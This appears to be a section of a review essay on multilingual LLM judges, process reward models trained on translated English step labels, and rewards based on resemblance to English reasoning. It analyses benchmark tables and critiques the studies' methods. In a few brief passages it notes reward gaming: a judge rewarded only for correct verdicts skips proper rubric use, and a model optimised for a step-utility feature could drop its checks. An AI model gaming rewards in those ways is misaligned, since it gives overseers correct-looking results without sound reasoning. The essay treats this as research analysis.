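A Telugu speaker might want to read a judge's reasoning in Telugu. To test whether this makes the judge less accurate, Anugraha and colleagues trained separate versions of mR3 on English reasoning, on reasoning that the teacher model wrote in the language of the example, and on English reasoning translated into that language. The most informative results come from languages with no examples in the training data. INCLUDE is a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge, used here in Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali. In the MGSM task, the judge decides whether a solution is correct.

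| 14-billion judge | Reasons in | INCLUDE, four unseen languages | MGSM, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | English | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Before training | the target language | 49.4% | 80.5% |
| Trained on English reasoning | English | 67.9% | 92.0% |
| Trained on target-language reasoning | the target language | 64.4% | 88.7% |
| Trained on translated reasoning | the target language | 56.6% | 80.1% |

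Training on reasoning in other languages made the judge much better at reasoning in Telugu, which is decent evidence of cross-lingual transfer. The judge still scores about 3 points lower on MGSM when it reasons in Telugu than when it reasons in English.

Swahili, one of the 21 languages sharing 33 examples, shows an even larger effect. When required to reason in Swahili, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 22.6% on MGSM before training and 78.0% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%, so the untrained model must often have failed to produce a usable verdict, and much of the improvement may come from producing one more often. Training on translated reasoning raised the score to only 32.0%.

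Barua and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to solve problems. Translated English traces usually worked better than traces written directly in the target language. The results may differ because Anugraha and colleagues kept only examples that the teacher had judged correctly while reasoning in the target language, which removes many of the teacher's worst traces.

They also asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate reasoning on a scale from 1 to 3. Seven of the languages had a single rater. These are the average ratings for the teacher's reasoning in the training data:

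| Reasoning | Factual correctness | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.97 | 2.81 |
| Written in the target language | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Translated from English | 2.78 | 2.64 |

Anugraha and colleagues attribute the order to the teacher's training, which was mainly in English, and to the slight unnaturalness of translated text. The translated reasoning makes the same argument as the English, so a worse argument can't explain its lower ratings. Translation may have introduced errors, or the raters may have noticed more faults in their own language than in English. The second possibility would also help explain why English was rated highest. The order is plausible, but the ratings alone don't establish it, because the differences are small compared with the variation in the ratings and the filter had already removed every example with a wrong verdict.

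The result was much clearer in a separate comparison of reasoning in the target language, where mR3 scored 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for coherence, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the untrained Qwen3-14B. Several raters said they preferred to read reasoning in their own language, even though the English training traces had higher ratings.

Rewarding a judge model for correct verdicts doesn't necessarily make it reason well. Anugraha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning, giving it +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The judge often reached the right verdict without properly applying the rubric, because the reward didn't depend on its reasoning.

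### Checks against human judgment

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how researchers check language models used as judges. It covers 33 papers, found in the ACL Anthology (the main archive of research on language processing) as it stood in November 2025, that used these models as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, two checked only its consistency, and eight did not check it.

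The count of 23 is generous, because a check in one language is enough for a paper to qualify. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check judged low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, another had three commercial models score answers in Yoruba, and the third treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages as correct by default. The review does not count how many papers used native speakers, so the number that used them in every language they judged is unknown, but it is at most 23.

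Researchers who did check found that people and language models agreed less when scoring answers in Bengali and Odia, and that GPT-4 tended to score higher than human raters, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Zhou and colleagues also found higher scores in languages with less text. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

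The mR3 study went further than most by recruiting speakers of Javanese, Albanian and Telugu, none of which were in the model's training data. But the speakers rated the model's rubrics and reasoning, not whether its verdicts matched the answers they would have chosen.

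## Checking steps: process reward models trained on translated English labels

Rewarding a judge only for its final verdict leaves its reasoning unchecked. Process reward models are meant to check it, but almost all step labels are on English text. To work around this, in February 2025 Wang and colleagues machine-translated two large English datasets, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese, and gave each translated step the label of its English original. The conference version appeared later that year as *Demystifying Multilingual Reasoning in Process Reward Modeling* (2025).

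### Where the English labels come from

Lightman and colleagues collected the human labels in PRM800K in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the labels, people judged several possible next steps at each point in a solution. In the second, they read whole solutions and stopped at the first bad step. For this phase, the researchers picked solutions that their reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They did this in ten rounds, retraining the model after each one. As a result, only 13% of the second-phase solutions reach the right answer, although 74% of the labelled steps are correct.

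The labellers could see the right final answer but no worked solution. To join the second phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. Their instructions allowed a negative label for a correct step if it contained a calculation that was hard to verify, so the label depends partly on how the step is written. Wang and colleagues' loss allows only two labels, and they don't say what they did with steps labelled neutral.

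Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with a language model:

1. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH.
2. Another model, LLemma-7B, continued each solution eight times from every step.
3. A step counted as good if at least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

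This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions, but the rule in the third step is lenient. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance that a step gets a good label is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

If LLemma-7B corrected the mistake in one out of ten continuations from the faulty line 36 − 5 = 29, the line would get a good label 57% of the time. A correct step would get a bad label 43% of the time if the problem were so hard that only one continuation in ten succeeded.

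Math-Shepherd reports that its method's labels matched hand labels on 86% of 160 GSM8K steps. That figure comes from four continuations per step by Llama 2 70B, a much larger model than the one that labelled the dataset, and agreement fell with more continuations. The accuracy of the dataset's labels is therefore unknown.

These labels record whether one small model could finish a problem in English from a given step. After the steps are translated into Swahili, the labels don't show whether a model could finish the problem in Swahili. That may be an advantage. If the labels came from a model continuing the solutions in Swahili, it would probably fail to finish from many correct steps, and those steps would be marked as bad.

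### Carrying a label into another language

The argument for copying English labels to translated steps is that an error such as 36 − 5 = 29 is wrong in every language. Labels should therefore stay correct for steps that are mostly equations, but copying them is riskier for steps with more words. Suppose the English step is "each of the 3 trays holds 12 eggs, so there are 36 eggs", and the translation says that the 3 trays hold 12 eggs altogether. The translated step is wrong, but the copied label still marks it as correct.

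Weixuan Wang and colleagues translated both datasets with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model. Every translated solution has the same number of steps as the original, so each label still corresponds to a step. The team did not check whether the labels were still correct after translation.

Later studies give some reason to doubt the quality of the translations. *LANG* (2026) compared three translators for making multilingual training data. A model trained on NLLB 3.3B's translations scored 25.1% on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics test, while training on GPT-4o-mini's gave 28.6% and on Claude Opus 4.5's 27.9%. Swahili is difficult even for stronger translators. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) translated GSM8K with GPT-4.1 and kept only the items whose question and answer both passed an automatic quality threshold, which left about 2,700 of 8,500.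 Many of the rejected translations may have been usable, but Wang and colleagues describe no such filter.

Translation damage also varies a lot between languages. For *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), native speakers corrected machine translations of 500 mathematics problems per language. They changed fewer than 10 problems in Hindi, 427 in Polish and all 500 in both Kazakh and Uzbek. Some corrections only fixed clumsy phrasing, but others repaired corrupted formulas, wrong mathematical terms and substituted names. The counts cover problems rather than labelled solutions, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of false step labels.

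### One language, English alone, or seven

Wang and colleagues trained three kinds of process reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The first kind was trained and tested on the same single language, the second was trained only on English, and the third was trained on all seven languages.

To test the reward models, the researchers had mathematics versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeekMath 7B write 64 solutions to each problem. The reward model scored every step, and the researchers selected the solution with the highest average score. The problems came from MGSM and from MATH500, which they translated with Google Translate. Both tests cover the seven training languages plus Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai, which were not in any reward model's step-label training data.

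The table shows the percentage of selected solutions with the right final answer.

| Test and solution writer | Training languages: one language | Training languages: English only | Training languages: all seven | Unseen languages: English only | Unseen languages: all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Mistral | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| MATH500, Llama | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
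| MATH500, DeepSeek | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| MGSM, Mistral | 76.0 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 45.2 | 45.1 |
| MGSM, Llama | 81.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 50.6 | 54.3 |
| MGSM, DeepSeek | 80.5 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 65.1 | 66.5 |

The paper reports averages of 39.1 and 39.4 for Mistral on MATH500 in the unseen languages. These are misprints, since the paper's own figures for the four languages average 32.9 and 33.3.

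The seven-language model is best or joint best on the training languages in every row, but the differences are mostly tiny. With Llama on MATH500, it gets 41 more answers right than the English-only model, out of 3,500. With Mistral, it gets one more right. Each language has only 500 or 250 questions, so differences of a point or two in a single language are well within sampling error.

The single-language model for English and the English-only model should be the same model, and their English scores match in five of the six rows. In the sixth, DeepSeek on MATH500, the scores are 63.0% and 62.4%. If the difference isn't another misprint, it suggests that chance variation between runs can change a score by about as much as the seven-language model's average lead in that row.

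The amount of training data may also differ. Wang and colleagues say they held the total fixed in a later experiment on the number of languages, but they don't say so for this one. The seven-language model may have had seven times as many examples as the others, all translations of the same solutions.

### The exception of Swahili

On MGSM, Swahili gives a much clearer result than these averages.

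| Solution writer | Swahili labels | English labels | All seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 36.0% | 27.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama | 62.4% | 50.4% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek | 32.0% | 18.4% | 30.0% |

On Swahili, the English-only model trails the Swahili-trained one by 9 to 14 points across the three solution writers. On the other six training languages, the English-only model averages 84.9%, 84.1% and 89.1% with the three writers, compared with 82.7%, 84.9% and 88.6% for the single-language models. English step labels work about as well as translated ones in German or Chinese, but not in Swahili. The Swahili result is also the best evidence that translated labels are still useful, since the Swahili-trained model was trained only on machine-translated text.

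This gap does not appear on MATH500, where the Swahili-trained and English-only models differ by only 0.2 points in Swahili with each writer. One plausible but untested reason is that MGSM problems are short stories, which a checker has to read, while MATH500 solutions contain more formulas.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a later study of reinforcement learning, found a similar difference between languages. It reports that training transfers well among languages with plenty of text, but that Swahili and Telugu benefit more from data in the language itself. English was often not the best source for transfer. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese the most. The study trained models that solve problems, not reward models that check the solutions.

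Wang and colleagues also found no link between how similar two languages are and how well labels transferred between them. When they trained on one language at a time and tested on MATH500, the Russian-trained model did best on French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai. None of these languages shares a script with Russian or is closely related to it. The differences between models were small, so some of these results may be due to chance.

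More seriously, they don't report which language the solutions were in. They describe the Mistral and Llama models as trained mostly on English, and such models may well answer a Swahili question in English. If they did, the English-only reward model was scoring English steps, and its results overstate how well step labels transfer.

The researchers attribute the fact that English labels sometimes beat labels in the target language to the English-heavy training of the Mistral and Llama models. But those models only write the solutions, and the checker starts from the same Qwen model in every case, so the explanation makes more sense if the solutions were partly in English. Another problem, as with Hong and colleagues' reward models, is that the English data were original text and the rest were translations.

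### Mixing training languages

In one of two further experiments on the mixture of languages, Wang and colleagues divided a fixed number of training examples equally among one to seven languages. When Llama generated the MGSM solutions, average accuracy rose up to about five training languages and then stopped improving. The best number of training languages varied between test languages.

They suggest that when there are many languages, each gets too few examples. Another likely reason is that the languages all contain the same solutions, so a sixth translation adds new wording but no new mathematics or kinds of mistake.

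The second experiment varied the share of English in the training data and split the rest equally among the other six languages. Adding as little as 1% English noticeably improved accuracy, especially in the unseen languages. Most of the improvement came before English reached 50% of the data, and accuracy then declined slightly. A mixture with 70% English still did better than English alone.

Some of the benefit of that first 1% may come from including original text rather than from English itself. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the exact peaks at five languages and 50% English deserve little weight. The more useful finding is that training on English alone does worse than training on a mixture. A developer can fix this cheaply by translating some of the data.

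The seven-language model's lead grew as the number of solutions rose from 2 to 64. The seven-language model also beat the English-only one when both were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. Both models were less accurate with LoRA than with full training, particularly on MATH500.

### Step labels against answer labels

Step labels cost more than final-answer labels, so they should produce a better reward model to justify the expense. Wang and colleagues compared a process reward model with an outcome reward model, both trained on the same seven languages, and averaged the results over all 11 test languages.

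| Test and solution writer | Single answer | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Mistral | 22.1% | 29.2% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| MATH500, Llama | 22.1% | 30.6% | 40.5% | 41.7% |
| MATH500, DeepSeek | 26.4% | 45.0% | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| MGSM, Mistral | 49.6% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| MGSM, Llama | 56.2% | 63.1% | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| MGSM, DeepSeek | 53.0% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 75.4% |

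A majority vote, which needs no trained checker, gives 41% to 79% of the process reward model's improvement over a single answer. Most of the rest usually comes from using a trained checker, with or without step labels. Step labels add 1.2 points or less in five of the six rows. The exception is Llama on MGSM, where they add 6.7 points, a difference the paper does not explain.

In Wang and colleagues' results for Mistral on MATH500, the outcome reward model averages 34.3% in the unseen languages and the process reward model 33.3%. This contradicts their claim that the process reward model outperforms the outcome reward model in all languages and with all three models generating solutions.

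Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that using an outcome reward model gave higher average accuracy than using a 72-billion-parameter process reward model with the same amount of computation. The process reward model chose among several continuations that the language model proposed at each point in a solution, while the outcome reward model chose among finished solutions.

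Son and colleagues also measured whether more computation made the guided model solve the same problems in all 14 languages. Its average accuracy rose steadily, but Fleiss' kappa, the measure of consistency across languages, showed no clear trend.

### Whether the step scores are right

Best-of-64 checks only final answers, so a process reward model can do well on it while misjudging individual steps. Math-Shepherd is an example in English. When its reward model chose among 256 solutions by a version of Llama 2 70B, the chosen solutions were right on 44.5% of MATH500 problems, compared with 39.4% for a majority vote and 40.4% for an outcome reward model.

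*ProcessBench* (2024) tests step scores directly. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. The score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which a model finds the first wrong step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepted everything would score 0. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists an F1 of 31.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both used as prompted judges, score 61.9 and 87.9. About half of the training examples in Wang and colleagues' study use the same Math-Shepherd labels. A good best-of-64 result in Swahili is therefore poor evidence that the reward model can find the first wrong step in a Swahili solution.

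Wang and colleagues examined step scores directly only once, on a subset of the Russian version of PRM800K's test set. They say they chose cases where the reward models' "final answers" were wrong, which is unclear because a reward model produces scores, not answers. They then found the first step each reward model misjudged and grouped these mistakes into steps 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15. The seven-language model made a smaller share of its first mistakes in the early steps.

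The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in early reasoning errors, which overstates the result. The mistakes are the checker's in judging the reasoning, not mistakes in the reasoning itself. The figures are also shares of each model's total mistakes, not error rates, so a model can have a smaller early share and still make more early mistakes. For example, 100 early mistakes out of 250 is a smaller share than 60 out of 100. The test solutions average 22 steps, so the three groups leave out a large part of a typical solution. The Russian labels are also copies of English ones, which nobody had checked.

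### Reinforcement learning with step rewards

Wang and colleagues also trained the Llama model with reinforcement learning, once using step rewards from the seven-language reward model and once using outcome rewards. These are its scores on MGSM with one answer per question.

| Language | Before training | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.4% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
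| German | 68.8% | 64.0% | 68.8% |
| Chinese | 59.6% | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Swahili | 33.6% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Bengali | 45.2% | 41.2% | 40.4% |
| Telugu | 17.6% | 20.4% | 18.0% |
| Average, seven training languages | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Average, four unseen languages | 42.1% | 39.9% | 41.1% |
| Average, all eleven | 56.2% | 55.9% | 58.0% |

Step rewards raised accuracy by 3.5 points in the languages that had step labels and lowered it by 1 point in the others. Swahili gained the most, with 19 more correct answers out of 250, while Bengali lost 12. Outcome rewards did better than step rewards in Chinese, Bengali and Telugu, although the paper says step rewards were consistently better.

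The Swahili gain is hard to credit to Swahili step labels. The training questions came from MetaMathQA, an English collection, and Wang and colleagues don't mention translating them. The model may have become better at mathematics, or at finishing its answers, in ways that carried over to Swahili. Outcome rewards alone raised the Swahili score by 5.2 points. The experiment lacks a comparison run with step rewards from the English-only reward model. If that run produced the same Swahili gain, the translated labels would have contributed nothing.

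Lundin and colleagues took a different approach to training a model to reason in Swahili. Their reward needs no step labels:

reward = G × (0.25 C + 0.50 A)

G is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the final answer is right. C measures how many short sequences of characters and words the reasoning shares with a reference solution in Swahili. The researchers state that C does not measure whether the steps are valid. In the egg problem, replacing 31 with 29 changes two characters, so the score would hardly change.

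The study's 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% on a Swahili version of MGSM. GPT-4o scored 68.0% with the same prompt and strict scoring, partly because it often broke the required answer format. But when two native speakers compared the solutions without knowing which model had written them, they preferred GPT-4o's overall. The sample was small and both speakers were co-authors, but the result suggests that a model can score higher on answers without writing better explanations.

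### Step labels in other languages

As of December 2026, no later process reward model appears to have been trained on step labels in several languages. No set of human step labels appears to have been published in a language other than English, though a small dataset in a single language may exist. Rajaee and colleagues' more recent multilingual reward model scores whole solutions. English data remain standard. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K, and *GPRM* (November 2026) uses ProcessBench to test whether a model can find the first error.

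*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) had people check whether reasoning in Hindi and Malayalam contained behaviours such as verifying an answer or backtracking, but not whether each step was correct. Hämmerl and colleagues had people rate whole reasoning traces without labelling the steps.

The gap is likely due in part to how much expert work labelling takes. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a newer test of step checking, took more than 500 hours of human work, mostly by people with advanced degrees in mathematics. A Swahili version would also need labellers who are fluent in the language. Lundin and colleagues say they used their own co-authors because people with both skills are hard to find.

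## Whether the features of good English reasoning predict correct answers elsewhere

Because step labels outside English are scarce, some researchers use English reasoning as the standard. During training, they give a model a higher reward when its Korean or Hindi reasoning resembles an English solution to the same problem. This assumes good reasoning has the same features in every language.

### Rewards for resembling English reasoning

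Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained two models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to reason in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They used GRPO, and the reward for a response to a Korean question works like this:

1. The response gets −1 if its format is wrong, or if its reasoning or answer is not entirely in Korean.
2. Otherwise, it gets 0 if the final answer is wrong.
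3. If the final answer is right, it gets 1 + A, where A is a number from 0 to 1 for how well its intermediate results match those of an English trace.

The English trace is one of the model's own correct solutions to the same question in English, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges the match.

Suppose the English trace for the egg problem goes through the values 36, 31 and 62. A Korean solution with the same steps would get a reward of about 2. Another might price all the eggs first (36 × 2 = 72), then subtract the value of the broken ones (72 − 10 = 62). It is equally correct, but the judge might score its match with the English trace at 0.5, for a reward of 1.5. If the other three solutions in its group follow the English steps, 1.5 is below the group's average of 1.875, so GRPO would make this correct solution less likely.

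The researchers tested their models on MMATH, which has 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. These are the results for the smaller model after one round of training, with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward | Right answer in the right language | Right answer in any language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 37.3% |
| Full reward | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| No reward for matching English | 34.4% | 35.8% |
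| No penalty for the wrong language | 9.3% | 50.5% |
| Accuracy reward only | 8.1% | 50.0% |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from the language penalty. Matching English reasoning adds 2.5 points, which is small compared with the variation Kirouane and Petrocheilos found between random seeds. Without the language penalty, the model scores highest on accuracy but answers in English. After a second round with the full reward, the smaller model reached 40.7% on the combined measure, and the larger one rose from 18.0% before training to 62.2%.

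The matching reward also needs a capable judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the combined score fell to 32.9%, lower than with no matching reward. The weaker judge made no difference in the five training languages, so the loss came from the other five.

Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, took their English reference from a much stronger model, Qwen3-235B. They translated training questions into eight languages, including Hindi, Polish and Korean, and rewarded a smaller model's response by

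reward = F × [ COMET(a, a_en) + cos(t, t_en) + cos(t′, t_en) ]

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, is used here to compare the model's answer a with the English reference answer a_en. The other two terms compare the reasoning, where t is the model's reasoning, t′ is its machine translation into English, and t_en is the reference reasoning. The cosine similarity, cos, compares the embeddings of two texts (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

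The researchers report average scores on four multilingual tests of mathematics, logic and knowledge.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 72.8 |
| Imitating translated English responses | 53.0 | 76.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a multilingual reward model | 52.0 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with the English reference | 59.6 | 80.2 |

The gains are 8.4 and 7.4 points. The figures in the paper's abstract, 16.41% and 10.17%, are the same gains relative to the starting scores. Both models also improved in all six tested languages that were not in the training data, including Swahili and Bengali.

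These gains are large, but it's unclear how much of them comes from resembling English reasoning. Every version of the reward Faisal and colleagues tried compares the reasoning as well as the answer, so no run rewards only a matching answer. The two reinforcement learning runs in the table also used different algorithms. Nothing in the reward checks the answer exactly, so the faulty egg solution, which differs from the correct one in only two numbers, would probably score almost as high.

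### Sixteen features in ten languages

In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested the assumption behind such rewards. They collected reasoning traces from two DeepSeek-R1 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion), which had to reason in the language of the question. The questions were in English, German, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. They came from MGSM-Rev2, a corrected version of MGSM with 250 problems, and from a set of 60 machine-translated AIME problems.

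GPT-4o labelled each step with its type, such as calculation or self-checking, and listed the earlier steps it depended on. The researchers then calculated 16 features of each trace and related each one to accuracy with a logistic regression, separately for every model and language:

P(correct) = σ(α + βz)

Here z is the feature's value, in standard deviations from the average for that language. The effect of a feature is the predicted accuracy at z = +1 minus the predicted accuracy at z = −1. For example, suppose α is 0 and β is 0.5 for the share of calculation steps in Thai. The predicted accuracy is 62% for a trace whose share is one standard deviation above average and 38% for a trace one standard deviation below, so the effect is about 24 points.

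Here are the main results.

| Feature | What it measures | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question translation | Estimated translation quality of the question | Positive |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning to the model's English trace | Positive |
| Structural similarity | Same types of step in the same order as the English trace | Positive; stronger than semantic similarity on AIME |
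| Number of steps | Length of the trace | Close to zero |
| Validity | How far earlier steps imply each step | Positive overall; negative in some languages on AIME |
| Direct utility | Share of steps that lead to the final answer | Positive |
| Indirect utility | Share of steps that those steps depend on | Positive |
| V-information | How much the trace raises the probability of the right answer | Positive |
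| Calculation | Share of steps | Mostly positive |
| Combining results | Share of steps | Mostly positive |
| Setting up the problem | Share of steps | Mostly negative |
| Expressing uncertainty | Share of steps | Mostly negative; positive in English on MGSM-Rev2 |
| Self-checking | Share of steps | On MGSM-Rev2, positive in English, negative in Swahili and Telugu |
| Stating the final answer | Share of steps | On AIME, positive in English, negative in some other languages |

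The researchers do not highlight a pattern for the remaining two features, planning and recalling facts. Most features have effects in the same direction in English and other languages, but their size varies. On MGSM-Rev2, the step features usually have larger effects outside English. On AIME, validity has a significantly larger effect in English.

V-information is a weak test of good reasoning, because a trace that ends in the right answer will usually make that answer more probable. Translation quality is a property of the question, and its positive effect fits Kang and colleagues' finding that models often fail because they misread the question.

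### Features that reverse

The reversal of self-checking may have more to do with how well a model handles Swahili than with how people reason in it. In one of Ki and colleagues' examples, three customers buy one DVD each, two buy two each, and three buy none. In the English trace, the model checks the number of customers, moves on, and gives the right answer, 7. In the Swahili trace, it repeatedly reopens points it had already settled and answers 10. GPT-4o gives both kinds of step the same label, although only the English checks are useful.

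A model confused by a question probably also checks and hesitates more. One Qwen3 model spent 39% of its steps in Swahili on uncertainty and solved 37% of the problems. In Bengali, it spent 22% on uncertainty and solved 90%. If confusion causes both the hesitation and the errors, training a model to check less in Swahili would remove a sign of confusion without helping the model understand the question.

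The reversal of validity matters more for step labels, since validity is the feature closest to a judgment that a step is correct. But the validity score is a poor measure of correctness. For each step, a classifier checks whether the earlier steps it depends on each imply it, and the step scores 0 if any of them contradicts it. One Qwen3 model's English traces on MGSM-Rev2 have an average validity of 0.09, although 98.8% of the answers are right. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's German traces average 0.36, with 76.4% of answers right. On AIME, many of the averages are about 0.02, which leaves little variation for a regression to use.

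The classifier, DeBERTa-v3, also learned from English text. Unless the researchers translated the traces first, its mistakes in other languages could weaken or reverse the measured effect of validity, even if valid steps matter equally in every language. That would be another failure of transfer, but of the classifier rather than the standard of good reasoning.

GPT-4o's labels have a similar problem. Native speakers checked them on two traces each in French, Russian and Chinese, and a majority agreed with 88% to 100% of the labels. Nobody checked them in Swahili or Telugu, the two languages where the link between self-checking and correct answers reversed.

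### Why English shows almost no effect on the easy test

None of the features strongly predicts accuracy for English traces on MGSM-Rev2. Ki and colleagues suggest that the problems are so easy in English that the models work out the answer internally and hardly rely on the written steps. They cite earlier work in support but don't test the explanation.

A simpler explanation is that there are few errors to predict. The two Qwen3 models score 98.8% and 98.4% in English, or three and four wrong answers in 250, so even a useful feature can't change predicted accuracy much. With an average accuracy of 98.8% and the same β of 0.5 as in the Thai example, predicted accuracy rises only from 98.0% to 99.3%. That is about 1 point, compared with 24 in the Thai example, although the feature predicts the same proportional change in the odds of a right answer.

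This explanation fits the Qwen3 models better than the weaker DeepSeek ones. The smallest DeepSeek model scores 68% even in Chinese, one of its better languages. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds recurring patterns without predefined features. In English, it found that traces in which the model questioned its own interpretation of the problem had accuracy 24 points higher on MGSM-Rev2. In Bengali, traces in which the model questioned the problem statement had accuracy 39 points lower. So features can predict errors in at least some English traces, and the hand-designed features may have missed them.

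### Choosing among 32 traces

The regressions compare traces of different problems, so a feature may predict accuracy only because it is more common on easy problems. To test whether the features help pick correct answers, Ki and colleagues had each model write 32 traces per problem and selected the one with the highest value of a feature. This removes differences in difficulty, because the traces all answer the same problem. Unlike Rajaee and colleagues' reward model, the method needs no training on marked solutions.

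The table shows the percentage of selected traces that have the right answer, averaged over the nine languages other than English. The MGSM-Rev2 figures are also averaged over the four models.

| Selected for | MGSM-Rev2 | AIME, DeepSeek 1.5B | AIME, DeepSeek 7B | AIME, Qwen3 4B | AIME, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 61.9 | 18.3 | 24.4 | 39.7 | 45.8 |
| Semantic similarity | 64.4 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 42.2 | 46.9 |
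| Structural similarity | 61.7 | 20.4 | 29.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Direct utility | 64.3 | 24.6 | 35.1 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| Indirect utility | 62.1 | 22.8 | 34.2 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| Combining results | 61.9 | 22.1 | 31.1 | 52.3 | 50.4 |
| Number of steps | 60.7 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 59.6 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

On the easy test, semantic similarity to English does as well as any feature, though most of its lead over random choice comes from the smallest model, which improves from 36.9% to 43.0%. On AIME, it gains 1 to 5 points, while direct utility gains 5 to 11. The researchers report that the AIME gains from both kinds of similarity are not statistically significant, but those from direct utility, indirect utility and combining results are significant for all four models.

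Selecting the longest trace clearly lowers accuracy on AIME, even though length had almost no effect in the regressions. A feature's average association with accuracy therefore does not reliably predict what happens when a developer selects for extreme values of that feature, as best-of-N does. Reinforcement learning could push the feature to even more extreme values.

Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. The paper doesn't report results for a majority vote among the 32 answers, which needs no features. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting achieved much of the improvement that a trained process reward model did. In the paper, the same problems were also used to find promising features and to test them, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. Of the features that reversed between languages, the paper tests selection only by expressions of uncertainty, not by validity,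 self-checking or stating the final answer. The case for language-specific rewards therefore rests mostly on the regressions.

### A feature can predict accuracy without measuring correctness

Direct utility is the most consistent of these features, but it can't distinguish the correct egg solution from the faulty one. In the faulty solution, 36 leads to 29 and 29 leads to 58, so every step contributes to the final answer and direct utility is 1. If the correct solution had an extra line checking the subtraction, 31 + 5 = 36, and no later step used it, only three of its four steps would contribute. Its utility would be 0.75, and selecting for utility would pick the faulty solution. Structural similarity has the same weakness, because both solutions have the same types of step in the same order.

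Direct utility probably works for choosing answers on AIME because low values identify traces in which the model wandered or got stuck. But a model trained to maximise direct utility could learn to leave out its checks.

Similarity to an English trace may predict accuracy because, when the English trace is correct, a trace that resembles it is more likely to contain the same intermediate results and answer. A correct French trace might be an equally good reference. Researchers could test this by measuring how closely Thai traces resemble correct solutions in English, French and Chinese. If similarity to each predicted accuracy equally well, the benefit would come from the reference being correct rather than from its being in English.

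The training results are still decent evidence that an English reference can help. If a developer has correct English solutions and nothing comparable in Thai, it hardly matters why the English ones help. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the Thai reasoning has become sound, or that reasoning in an English-like way is better than another correct approach.

### How much correct solutions differ

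*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar correct solutions are across languages. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 500 questions from each of three tests in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The researchers compared two reasoning traces only if both answers were right and a language-model judge had accepted the reasoning.

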